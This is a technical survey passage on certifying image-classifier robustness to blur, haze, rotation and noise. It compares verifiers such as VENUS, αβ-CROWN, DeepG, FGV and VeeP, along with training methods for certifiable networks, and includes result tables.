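The filtered versions of an image form a straight segment, which the linear layer reproduces exactly, so a verifier such as DeepPoly loses precision only inside the network itself. Rotated versions form a curve, so linear bounds that enclose them also include images that are not rotations of the original.

The straight segment also avoids the problem that Mohapatra and colleagues identified for rotation, where a one-pass proof must cover averages of the image at different angles. For a cross-fade, the average of two filtered images is the same image filtered at an intermediate strength, which the certificate has to cover anyway. Any counterexample the verifier reports is a strength z at which the network actually misclassifies the filtered image.

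The linear layer does not clip its output, so sharpened pixel values can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A proof about those values doesn't automatically apply to the clipped image that a screen or file would hold. Two ReLUs per pixel could add the clipping exactly, since ReLU(p) − ReLU(p − 1) equals p clipped to the range from 0 to 1. But clipping bends the straight segment, so some of its advantage would disappear.

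### How many images the known-kernel method certifies

Brückner and Lomuscio tested their method with VENUS, the verifier that PWL also uses, and let it divide the range of z wherever one pass was too imprecise. Three of their four benchmarks come from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. One of these, mnist_fc, has three fully connected MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. The fourth benchmark is a ResNet18, a standard image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10. With 11.7 million parameters, it is far larger than any network in the DeepG tests.

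The table gives the number of proofs out of 45 queries for mnist_fc and 50 for ResNet18. A proof at strength 0.2 covers every z from 0 to 0.2.

| Kernel size | Strength up to | MNIST: box blur | MNIST: motion blur, 45° | MNIST: sharpening | ResNet18: box blur | ResNet18: motion blur, 45° | ResNet18: sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 44 | 44 | 45 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
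| 5 | 0.2 | 44 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 36 | 41 | 45 | 22 | 26 | 43 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 44 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 20 | 30 | 43 | 14 | 21 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 44 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 9 | 16 | 43 | 10 | 17 | 40 |

Across six filters, four sizes and five strengths, VENUS settled all 5,400 MNIST queries and all 6,000 ResNet18 queries within the limit of 30 minutes per query. Each query it did not prove has a counterexample, so the falling rates reflect the networks' weakness to strong blur, and tighter bounds could not raise them. Raising them would take different networks, and a later section covers training against blur. In DeepG's tests, by contrast, up to two thirds of the images remained undecided.

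If the reported times are totals in seconds for each setting, an MNIST query took about 2 seconds and a ResNet18 query took between 75 and 300. Brückner and Lomuscio found that kernel size and filter strength affected the certified rate much more than network size did.

The networks were much more robust to sharpening than to blur. Brückner and Lomuscio attribute this to blur destroying information, while sharpening emphasises edges and texture. The direction of motion blur also mattered for digits. With 9 × 9 kernels at full strength, mnist_fc had 26 proofs at 0°, 16 at 45°, 36 at 90° and 13 at 135°, so testing only one direction could have missed most of the weakness. On ResNet18, the four directions differed by only four proofs.

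For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio ran VENUS on the box from Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's method. Even with 3 × 3 kernels, VENUS certified no images on any of the four benchmarks, and it found a counterexample in the box for nearly every image. They describe this baseline as covering all kernels with weights between 0 and 1, although the weights must also add up to 1. The comparison is between two different properties, so it doesn't show whether the networks are safe against arbitrary kernels. A counterexample in the box may be an image that no single kernel can produce.

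Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, obtained a similar contrast with a different verifier, NeuralSAT. Their tool VeriS uses the same cross-fade for images and for filters on sound recordings and heart signals. On 1,620 motion-blur queries for three image networks, with 30 seconds for each, it proved 1,099, found counterexamples for 456 and left 65 undecided. It proved 523 of 540 queries at strengths up to 0.1, but only 202 of 540 at strengths up to 1. A neighbourhood box, which they had widened to allow negative weights, again proved none, though they acknowledge that their version may not be the tightest possible.

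The high rates at low strength should be interpreted with some caution. At a strength of 0.2, even the 9 × 9 box blur leaves about 80% of each pixel's weight at the centre, so the image is still mostly sharp.

A partial cross-fade is also a poor model of a smaller camera movement. At half strength, the nine-pixel motion blur puts a weight of 0.56 on the centre and 0.056 on each of the other eight pixels, which looks like a sharp image with a faint nine-pixel smear. A camera that moved about half as far would produce a five-pixel smear with a weight of 0.2 on each pixel, and the segment does not contain that image. Certifying the five-pixel kernel separately adds a second segment but still leaves out intermediate blur lengths.

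### Gaussian blur of varying width

A Gaussian kernel, the usual model for an image that is out of focus, raises the same problem. It gives a pixel at distance r from the centre a weight proportional to

exp(−r² / (2σ²))

and then divides all the weights by their sum. The width σ sets how far the blur spreads. Fading in a Gaussian kernel of fixed width is linear, so Brückner and Lomuscio's construction would handle it. Varying σ is not. Along a row of five pixels, the weights are:

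| Kernel | Centre | Each pixel at distance 1 | Each pixel at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.106 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.403 | 0.244 | 0.054 |
| Equal mix of these two | 0.595 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.75 | 0.532 | 0.219 | 0.015 |

No mix of the narrow and wide kernels gives the weights for σ = 0.75, because the mix would have to be 82% wide kernel to match the weight at distance 1 but 28% to match the weight at distance 2. The blurred images therefore follow a curve as σ grows, so a verifier needs to split the range of σ into pieces and bound the images over each piece, as it does for rotation. This should be easier than for rotation because the weights change smoothly with σ. DeepG's method could compute these bounds.

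Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, an early attempt to verify networks against realistic image changes, defined blur strength through the width of a Gaussian kernel. They only tested blur, by running the network at individual strengths. Their formal proofs covered haze, which they modelled as a cross-fade between the image and a single colour C:

(1 − ε)·x + ε·C

This is linear in the haze density ε, so the complete solver Marabou could handle it directly.

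One of their haze results shows why testing is not enough even with a single linear parameter. They used binary search to find the lowest density that causes an error. This method repeatedly halves the range and assumes that the network stays wrong at all densities above the first error. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, the search gave a density of 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723, where the network classified the truck as an automobile. The network gave the same wrong answer at 0.15, but the search missed this first range of errors because the network was right again at 0.18 and 0.2 before going wrong at 0.365.

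### Free weights and pixel noise

Known kernels don't cover intermediate directions, uneven smears or sensor noise. In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to cover all three with a tool, VeriDou. It gives each kernel weight a separate variable with its own lower and upper limits, and adds an independent noise term to each pixel.

This too is exactly linear for a fixed image. A kernel with a single weight of 1 produces a shifted copy of the image, so the filtered image is the original plus a weighted sum of shifted copies. With z_kl as the change in the weight at position (k, l), I_kl as the copy shifted by that amount, and r as the noise, the input to the network is

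I + Σ z_kl · I_kl + r

One linear layer can compute this formula. For a 5 × 5 kernel and an MNIST image, the layer has 25 inputs for the weights and 784 for the noise. The noise comes after the blur, as sensor noise does in a camera. If the filter also blurred the noise, the formula would contain products of z and r and would no longer be linear.

VeriDou bounds each weight separately and does not require the weights to add up to 1. In the printed example for 5 × 5 motion blur at all angles from 0° to 45°, eleven weights can each take any value from 0 to 1/5. They can therefore add up to anything from 0, which turns the image black, to 2.2, which more than doubles the brightness of a uniform area. The bounds thus include images that real motion blur would not produce. The same four researchers had warned in the VeriS paper that separate variables for the kernel values would not keep their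 sum at 1 and might return spurious solutions.

Replacing the centre weight with 1 minus the sum of the other weights ensures that the weights sum to 1, removes one variable and keeps the layer linear.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues ran 14,340 queries on five networks, using kernel sizes of 5, 7 and 9, with 30 seconds per query. The noise could change pixels by up to 0.04. The table gives the results with the verifier αβ-CROWN for motion blur at 0° and over the range 0° to 30°. For the range, the known kernels were for individual angles such as 0°, 15° and 30°.

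| Permitted changes | 0°: proved | 0°: counterexample | 0°: undecided | 0–30°: proved | 0–30°: counterexample | 0–30°: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kernels | 169 | 73 | 58 | 189 | 48 | 33 |
| Free weights | 135 | 120 | 45 | 98 | 136 | 36 |
| Free weights, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 | 71 | 153 | 46 |
| Free weights, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 | 51 | 168 | 51 |

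Duong, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that earlier methods overstated robustness. The proofs for known kernels remain correct, since each covers exactly the images it describes, but the table shows that many of those images have misclassified images close by. For the networks trained on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, combining free weights with noise led to counterexamples in 99% of cases, counting only those that a standard measure of visual similarity rated as close to the original. Because the weights need not add up to 1, some of these counterexamples may reflect changes in brightness rather than blur.

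Extra variables also make verification harder. In a test with arbitrary kernels, as the share of weights that could vary rose from 20% to 100%, proofs for one of the three groups of kernels fell from 132 to 74 and undecided queries rose from 87 to 168. Counterexamples also fell, from 81 to 58, although letting more weights vary should create more of them. The verifier probably ran out of time before finding them.

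### A learned model of a sensor's blur

In some systems, the blur follows a known physical model that is too complicated for a verifier. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, an airborne wildfire detector made by the defence company Elbit Systems. The detector looks for early-stage fires from far away, when they are smaller than one pixel of its infrared sensor. The sensor's optics spread a fire's light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. How the light spreads depends on the fire's position within the central pixel and on a blur parameter σ, which varies slightly between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances.

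The sensor's manufacturer supplies a simulation that computes the 25 pixel values from the two position coordinates and σ, but it is nonlinear and uses operations that verifiers do not support. Refaeli and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 18,521 parameters, to approximate it. The network's four inputs are the two position coordinates, σ and the fire's intensity. A fixed linear layer adds its 5 × 5 output to a real background image, and the result goes into the detector, which has 92,481 parameters. The whole chain is an ordinary neural network with four inputs, so αβ-CROWN can analyse it. The verifier tries to prove that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of the four inputs within their limits.

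Such a proof applies only to the patches that the learned network produces. Refaeli and colleagues report that the network's errors on training and validation data were below the sensor's noise level, but this leaves some things unproved, which a later section covers.

With one GPU and up to four hours per query, αβ-CROWN proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. These add up to 2,011 backgrounds, although the set-up description gives 1,698. Finding a counterexample took 44 seconds on average, and a proof took 8,014 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. The paper's average of 2,188 seconds over all queries counts each timeout as zero. Counting timeouts at the full four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or three hours.

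Refaeli and colleagues also checked whether brightening a fire of fixed shape, up to twice its original brightness, could ever lower the same detector's score below its starting value. Brightness is a single linear parameter, so this needs only a linear layer with one input, like the cross-fade for blur. Using one CPU core per query, αβ-CROWN resolved all 2,011 cases within five minutes each. It proved that the score could not fall below its starting value in 1,134 cases and found counterexamples in the other 877.

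## Splitting the range and running the network verifier

Given image bounds for one piece of the parameter range, the network verifier has to prove that the network classifies every image within those bounds correctly. The proof is much easier if the bounds record how each pixel depends on the parameter.

### Two pixels and one parameter

Suppose an image has two pixels, p₁ = θ and p₂ = 1 − θ, with θ in [0, 1]. Linear bounds in θ give a pixel sum of exactly 1, while separate intervals for each pixel allow any sum from 0 to 2.

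A small network shows how this affects a proof. It has three neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − 0.5), h₂ = ReLU(p₁), h₃ = ReLU(p₁ − p₂)

Let the class margin, the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, be M = h₁ + h₂ − h₃. The proof succeeds if M is positive for every θ. DeepPoly and CROWN look for a lower bound on M by working backwards from it:

1. **From the margin to the ReLUs.** A lower bound on M needs lower bounds on h₁ and h₂, but an upper bound on h₃, because h₃ has a minus sign.
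2. **From the ReLUs to the pixels.** The input of h₁ is always 0.5 and the input of h₂ is never negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged. The input of h₃ is 2θ − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, so its upper bound is the line (p₁ − p₂ + 1)/2. Putting these into M gives M ≥ 1.5p₁ + 1.5p₂ − 1.
3. **From the pixels to the parameter.** Replacing p₁ with θ and p₂ with 1 − θ cancels θ and leaves M ≥ 0.5.

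The correct label therefore wins for every θ, and 0.5 is the true minimum.

If the verifier stops at the pixels and lets each vary independently over [0, 1], the lower bound is −1 and the proof fails. A complete verifier would also fail on the square [0, 1]², because the square includes the image with both pixels black, which no value of θ produces. On that image, all three neurons output 0 and the two labels tie.

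### Substituting back to the parameter

In a real image, each pixel has a lower line and an upper line. Suppose back-substitution has reached

M ≥ Σ w_j · p_j + d

where w_j is the weight of pixel j. The verifier replaces a pixel with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The result has the form M ≥ αθ + β, and a straight line reaches its minimum at one end of the piece. With several parameters, the minimum is at a corner of the box.

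Cohen and colleagues built this last substitution into auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds for neural networks. Super-DeepG is a custom layer that users put in front of the classifier. It takes θ as input, outputs the transformed image, and computes linear bounds on that image in terms of θ. CROWN can substitute back through it as through any other layer. Users can also choose CROWN-IBP, a faster and looser variant that uses intervals for the inner neurons and linear bounds for the final margin.

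Yang and colleagues also verify networks with auto_LiRPA, but FGV gives it only a constant interval for each pixel, so there is no θ left to substitute.

### Counting the pieces

Certification over a wide range requires a proof for every piece, and the pieces must cover the range without gaps. If the verifier cuts parameter i, with range R_i, into pieces of width d_i, then

number of pieces = (R₁/d₁) × (R₂/d₂) × …

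with each quotient rounded up. Rotation by up to 30 degrees either way has a range of 60 degrees, so 1-degree pieces give 60 proofs per image. Translation by up to one pixel either way, horizontally and vertically, gives 10 × 10 = 100 proofs with pieces 0.2 pixels wide. Five parameters cut into ten parts each give 100,000.

The widths need not be equal. In their MNIST test with five parameters, Yang and colleagues cut shearing into 16 parts, rotation into 64 and scaling into 16. They did not cut contrast or brightness at all. The following counts come from the piece widths they list:

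| MNIST change | Pieces | FGV's time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 240 | 0.00045 s |
| Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 3,200 | 0.0048 s |
| Translation ±2 pixels both ways | 6,400 | 0.0090 s |
| Shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 16,384 | 0.024 s |

The time is almost proportional to the number of pieces, at 1.4 to 1.9 microseconds per piece. The number of parameters has little effect on the time beyond changing the number of pieces.

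### What finer pieces gain

Smaller pieces tighten the image bounds and also reduce approximation error inside the network. In the two-pixel example, cutting the range at θ = 0.5 makes the input of h₃ negative or zero on the left half and positive or zero on the right. The ReLU is then linear on each half, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it, and the margin is exactly 0.5 + θ on the left and 1.5 − θ on the right.

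*Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) gives a general proof that partitioning the input set tightens linear programs that approximate ReLU networks, and that their error goes to zero as the parts get finer.

Intervals can also prove the two-pixel property, but they need five equal pieces. With four, the lower bound on the margin over the last piece is 0, which is too low to prove the property. With five, the last piece runs from 0.8 to 1 and the bound is 0.1. All three ReLU inputs are nonnegative on that piece, so the network is linear there. The bound is still below the true minimum of 0.5 because intervals don't capture how the two pixels change together.

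In larger networks, this loss can be too great for splitting to overcome. Cohen and colleagues ran FGV and Super-DeepG on a CIFAR-10 network from the DeepG tests, using rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. The network had been trained on adversarial examples but not for interval bounds. It classified 74 of the 100 test images correctly before rotation.

| Method | Width of each piece | Pieces per image | Certified | Time per image |
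|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1,000,000 | 23% | 44.40 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10,000,000 | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

FGV also levelled off at 24% for scaling, where Super-DeepG certified 75%, and at 23% for shearing, where Super-DeepG certified 69%. The gap was smaller on a Tiny ImageNet network without geometric training, where FGV reached 35% for scaling and 47% for shearing, one percentage point below Super-DeepG in each case. For rotation on that network, FGV reached 10% before the GPU ran out of memory, while Super-DeepG certified 18%.

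### Why tiny boxes still fail

Interval bound propagation ignores the signs of the weights when it computes widths. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, half with weight 0.05 and half with weight −0.05, its output does not change when all the inputs rise by the same amount. The interval calculation still makes the output interval 50 times as wide as each input interval.

Four such layers in a row would widen an interval by a factor of 50⁴, or 6.25 million, if no ReLU narrowed it. Pixel intervals a millionth wide would then give score intervals more than 6 wide. Making the pieces ten times smaller narrows the score intervals by a factor of ten, which is not enough to offset the fiftyfold widening from one extra layer.

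Yang and colleagues saw this in a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road. They split rotations of up to 2 degrees either way into pieces of 0.001 degrees, which kept the pixel intervals to an average width of 0.0008. With ordinary training, the certified range of steering angles was still 180 degrees, from hard left to hard right, although the network's average error was only 6 degrees. Training designed for FGV reduced the certified range to 5.4 degrees.

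This growth does not fully explain why the CIFAR-10 rate stayed at 23%. In exact arithmetic, the score intervals shrink to nothing as the pieces do, so small enough pieces would certify every image that the network classifies correctly at all angles. Cohen and colleagues give no cause for the plateau, but rounding may contribute. A rotation of 0.000002 degrees moves even the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by less than a millionth of a pixel width, which is about the smallest step that a 32-bit number can represent at that distance from the centre. Once rounding errors are as large as the intervals, cutting the range into smaller pieces no longer tightens them.

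Linear bounds avoid most of the growth because opposite effects of θ cancel before the verifier computes a range. The remaining growth comes from the image bounds and from ReLUs whose inputs can be either positive or negative.

On a network trained for FGV, many crude pieces can work as well as fewer precise ones. When Cohen and colleagues tested such a network on the same CIFAR-10 rotations, FGV certified 63.2% of the images with 0.0002-degree pieces in 1.04 seconds per image, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1% with 0.0125-degree pieces in 0.97 seconds.

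### Choosing where to cut

Most of these methods cut the range into equal pieces. This wastes time where wider pieces would pass, and the proof still fails where the pieces are too wide. The usual alternative is to run the verifier on the whole range and halve each piece that fails, but this spends time on many pieces that are far too wide.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, instead predict a good width for the next piece from the previous attempts. Their tool, VeeP, fits two curves. One describes how the lower bound on the margin falls as the piece gets wider. The other describes the width certified per second, for a piece of width δ, as

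speed = α · δ · exp(−β · δ)

Very narrow pieces each cover little of the range, while very wide ones take the verifier much longer in large networks. VeeP covers the range fastest with pieces of width δ = 1/β. It chooses this width if the first curve predicts a positive margin there, and otherwise the nearest width that should pass. It then reduces the chosen width slightly for safety. In one ImageNet example with changing brightness, VeeP started with pieces of width 0.0001 and 0.001, then moved to 0.0028.

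A poor prediction slows verification but can't make the result unsound, because the verifier still checks every piece. If a piece fails verification, VeeP tries a narrower one, down to a fixed minimum width.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, with a limit of 90 minutes. On average, VeeP certified at least 96% of the largest certifiable range in 29 minutes. Halving the range reached 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting it into equal pieces reached 73% in 62 minutes. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times faster than halving and 10.2 times faster than using equal pieces.

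They did not test rotation, where each new piece also needs new image bounds. Equal pieces have an advantage on a GPU because it can process many at once, whereas VeeP needs the result for one piece before choosing the next.

### Splitting the range or splitting the ReLUs

When a ReLU's input may have either sign, complete verifiers instead split the ReLU into its two linear cases. With k such ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, although solvers rule out many early.

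In the two-pixel network, splitting h₃ into cases divides the problem at θ = 0.5, just as cutting the parameter range there does. This is why cutting the range works so well with one parameter. When the pixels follow a straight line, as in a cross-fade to a blurred image, the input of each first-layer ReLU changes sign at most once. Twenty undecided ReLUs in that layer then divide the range into at most 21 pieces, rather than 2²⁰ (about a million). Curved pixel paths and deeper layers can add more sign changes, but these still occur at points along the range of a single parameter.

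Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens both the image bounds and the network bounds. Splitting ReLUs leaves the image bounds unchanged, so it cannot remove the black image from the two-pixel square. This is why Super-DeepG, with smaller pieces and an incomplete verifier, could certify more rotated MNIST images than PWL with a complete verifier.

When there are many parameters, splitting ReLUs works better than splitting the parameter ranges. A blurred MNIST image with independent noise on every pixel has 784 noise variables, and cutting each range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. A verifier that splits ReLUs can prioritize those that affect the margin most.

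### Reusing proofs between pieces

Neighbouring pieces of a rotation range produce similar images, so their proofs repeat much of the same work. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) saves part of this work with templates. A template is a box of values at one of the network's inner layers, where the verifier has already proved that all values in the box lead to the correct label.

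To make a template, the method rotates the image to an angle in the middle of the range and searches for the largest ball of pixel changes around it that the verifier can certify. It encloses the ball's values at the chosen layer in a box, then rescales the box to the largest size that the verifier can certify from that layer to the output. For each piece of the rotation range, the verifier computes the possible values at that layer. If they all lie inside the template, the verifier has proved the piece and can skip the remaining layers. If not, it continues as usual, so a failed match adds time but doesn't reduce precision.

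With r pieces, the expected time is

template time + r · (time to reach the layer + matching time + (1 − ρ) · time for the remaining layers)

where ρ is the share of pieces that match. An early template saves more layers per match, but fewer pieces match it. Later layers respond less to details of individual pixels, so different pieces look more alike there.

Fischer and colleagues tested this on 100 MNIST images and a network with seven layers of 200 neurons. They combined rotation of up to 2 degrees with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) reused the set-up in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, which is the source of the piece counts below. Fischer and colleagues' running times grow roughly in line with these counts.

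| Parts per parameter | Pieces | Images certified | Time, no sharing | Time, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 73% | 3.06 s | 1.87 s |
| 6 | 216 | 91% | 9.29 s | 3.81 s |
| 8 | 512 | 93% | 20.64 s | 7.48 s |
| 10 | 1,000 | 95% | 38.50 s | 13.38 s |

Sharing made certification 1.6 to 2.9 times faster, with the largest gain for the finest pieces. The table also shows that the returns from splitting diminish quickly, since going from eight parts to ten nearly doubled the number of pieces but certified only two more images.

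In a harder test, Fischer and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 40 degrees either way and split that range into 200 pieces. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces but only 15% of the images, because a single failed piece prevents certification of the whole range. The other 85 images had proofs for about 158 of their 200 pieces on average, and those proofs remain valid for the angles they cover. With three templates at different angles, 58.5% of the pieces matched and the time fell from 11.79 to 8.34 seconds.

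Convolutional networks benefit less because each neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the image. A template may therefore allow no variation at a neuron whose value varies in some piece. Matches become likely only in later layers, where they save less work.

Das and colleagues identified a more general obstacle. They call a ReLU unstable for a piece if its input interval includes both negative and positive values. A template that contains several pieces is unstable at every neuron where any of those pieces is unstable. If the pieces are unstable at different neurons, the template accumulates the imprecision from all of them, and the verifier may fail to prove the label from it. Sharing therefore works best when most neurons are stable across most pieces.

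Their timings are for changes to a few pixels, with 75,000 queries per image. When few queries matched a template, using templates at fixed layers slowed verification by 1% to 14%. Their tool FastCert tries 200 sample queries per image, then decides whether to use templates and, if so, how many and at which layers. It was 1.13 times faster on average than fixed templates. Where templates could not help, it slowed verification by only 1.6%.

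Das and colleagues measured how often pieces matched for rotation combined with contrast and brightness, but not how much time this saved. The match rate again varied with the layer and the network's training. The largest measured speedup for geometric changes is therefore still the factor of 2.9, which is small compared with the growth in the number of pieces. With five parameters, splitting every range into about 24% more parts multiplies the number of pieces by about 2.9, which cancels the speedup.

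## Training networks that can be certified

A proof depends on what the network does with every image inside the bounds, including images that no rotation produces. The network's accuracy depends only on what it does with real images, so the same verifier can succeed on one network and fail on another that is equally accurate.

In the two-pixel image from the previous section, p₁ = θ and p₂ = 1 − θ. One network could have the class margin 2(p₁ + p₂) − 1 and another 100(p₁ + p₂) − 99. The pixels add up to 1, so both margins are 1 at every θ. But on a piece of width δ, interval bounds allow the sum to fall to 1 − δ, which gives lower bounds of 1 − 2δ on the first margin and 1 − 100δ on the second. Certification therefore needs three equal pieces for the first network and 101 for the second.

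Linear bounds would certify both networks in one pass because the values of these pixels change linearly. For rotated images, a gap remains between the lower and upper linear bounds, and large weights magnify it in the same way.

### Six ways to train one network

Balunović and colleagues measured how much training matters for DeepG. They trained the same small MNIST network in six ways and certified each version against shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. Three techniques, alone or combined, made the difference:

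- **Augmentation** randomly shifts each training image, here by up to four pixels, before the network sees it.
- **Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD)** searches a pixel ball around each image for a change that raises the loss, then trains on the changed image.
- **DiffAI** bounds the network's scores over a whole pixel ball by abstract interpretation and trains on the worst scores that the bounds allow.

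In the table, all columns after the first give shares of the correctly classified images. "Left open" again means that DeepG found no proof and the random attack found no error.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Error found | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 52.0% | 0% | 12.0% | 36% |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 46.5% | 50% |
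| PGD | 98.9% | 45.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 34% |
| DiffAI | 98.4% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 32% |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 22% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 98.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% | 28% |

Clean accuracy (the share of unchanged test images classified correctly) hardly varies between training methods, but DeepG's certified rate ranges from 12% to 77%. Augmentation removed most of the real errors, but half the images stayed undecided. Adding PGD cut the undecided share to 22%. Balunović and colleagues had expected this, because the extra images inside the bounds resemble pixel noise. Training on noise alone did much less, since it doesn't teach a network to recognise a shifted digit.

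DiffAI with augmentation was the only training that let interval bounds certify a useful share of the images. On larger networks that benefit had a high price. Balunović and colleagues certified two CIFAR-10 networks against rotations of up to 2 degrees either way:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG | Verifier time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
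| ResNet-Tiny, 312,000 neurons | PGD | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% | 528 s |
| ResNet-18, 558,000 neurons | DiffAI | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 1,652 s |

The certified rates match 72 of 79 correctly classified images for ResNet-Tiny and 37 of 45 for ResNet-18. If both tests started from 100 images, as in the paper's other experiments, DeepG certified almost twice as many images on ResNet-Tiny as on ResNet-18, even though intervals could barely certify ResNet-Tiny.

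### Putting the verifier into the training loss

PGD and DiffAI train on pixel balls, which poorly match the images a rotation produces. Yang and colleagues built their fast interval verifier, FGV, so that they could train on bounds for the transformation itself, a method they call Certified Geometric Training (CGT).

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss ℓ, which is large when the scores favour a wrong label. CGT adds a second loss, computed from the worst scores that the verifier cannot rule out. For a piece S of the parameter range, let f̂(S) be the list of scores with the lower bound for the correct label c and the upper bound for every other label. If c still has the highest score in this list, the piece is certified. With the range cut into K pieces, the ideal loss for an image x is

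τ · ℓ(f(x), c) + (1 − τ) · (1/K) · Σ ℓ(f̂(S_k), c)

where the weight τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary accuracy counts against the worst case.

An example with two labels shows what the second term does. The usual classification loss (cross-entropy) is then ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Suppose the scores are 3 for the correct label and 1 for the wrong one, so the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If interval bounds put the scores in [1.5, 4.5] and [−0.5, 2.5], the worst-case margin is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, with a loss of 1.31. An ordinary training step would change little, because the network is already right. CGT keeps adjusting the network until the two intervals separate, either by moving the scores apart or by narrowing the intervals. Narrowing the intervals favours networks like the one with margin 2(p₁ + p₂) − 1.

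The sum over all pieces is too slow to compute. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, Yang and colleagues trained with pieces 0.001 degrees wide, so K would be 20,000. CGT instead draws one random θ for each batch of images and uses a single piece around it, from θ − ν to θ + ν:

τ · ℓ(f(g(θ)), c) + (1 − τ) · ℓ(f̂([θ − ν, θ + ν]), c)

The first term now uses the image transformed at θ, so it also serves as data augmentation. Sharing one piece across the batch lets FGV reuse its interpolation weights for every image. One pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take more than two hours with Semantify-NN, at 33 seconds per batch, but took about 3.5 seconds with CGT.

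Training uses only one piece per image in each pass through the data. The CIFAR-10 training ran 90 passes with the worst-case term switched on, so it used at most 90 of the 20,000 pieces for each image, less than half a percent. The network has to generalize from those angles to the rest. Training therefore proves nothing by itself, and FGV still has to check every piece afterwards.

Yang and colleagues introduced the worst-case term gradually. They first trained the classifiers for 15 or 30 passes on the ordinary loss alone, then lowered τ steadily from 1 to 0.5 while widening the pieces from zero to their final size. To choose that size, they started with pieces whose widest pixel intervals were about as large as the pixel balls that others use in training, and narrowed the pieces if the trained network did poorly on held-out images. For CIFAR-10 rotation, the final pixel intervals were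 less than 0.001 wide, far narrower than the starting ones.

### What CGT achieved

Yang and colleagues compared CGT and FGV with Balunović and colleagues' combination of PGD, augmentation and DeepG. The certified rates here are shares of all the images tested (100 for DeepG and 10,000 for FGV), including those that the network misclassifies before any change.

| Change | Clean, PGD and augmentation | Clean, CGT | Certified, DeepG | Certified, CGT with FGV |
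|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 99.1% | 99.1% | 86% | 94.2% |
| MNIST: translation ±2 pixels both ways | 99.1% | 99.2% | 77% | 89.8% |
| MNIST: scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 34% | 92.6% |
| MNIST: shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 72% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 71.2% | 80.5% | 65% | 63.2% |
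| CIFAR-10: rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 68.5% | 70.1% | 39% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10: scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 73.2% | 71.3% | 43% | 42.3% |

The largest gain, from 34% to 92.6%, is for the MNIST combination with four parameters. The comparison overstates CGT's advantage on plain MNIST rotation, because DeepG later reached 98% with narrower pieces. On CIFAR-10 rotation, CGT with FGV and DeepG each certified 65% of the same 100 images, but CGT's network was 9 percentage points more accurate.

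Yang and colleagues concluded that training for certification and then using a fast, imprecise verifier works better than applying a precise verifier to other networks. They also trained networks in four ways and ran FGV on all of them, to separate the effect of training from that of the verifier. "Interval training" here means training on interval bounds over a pixel ball around each augmented image.

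| Training | MNIST translation: clean | MNIST translation: certified | CIFAR-10 rotation: clean | CIFAR-10 rotation: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| PGD and augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
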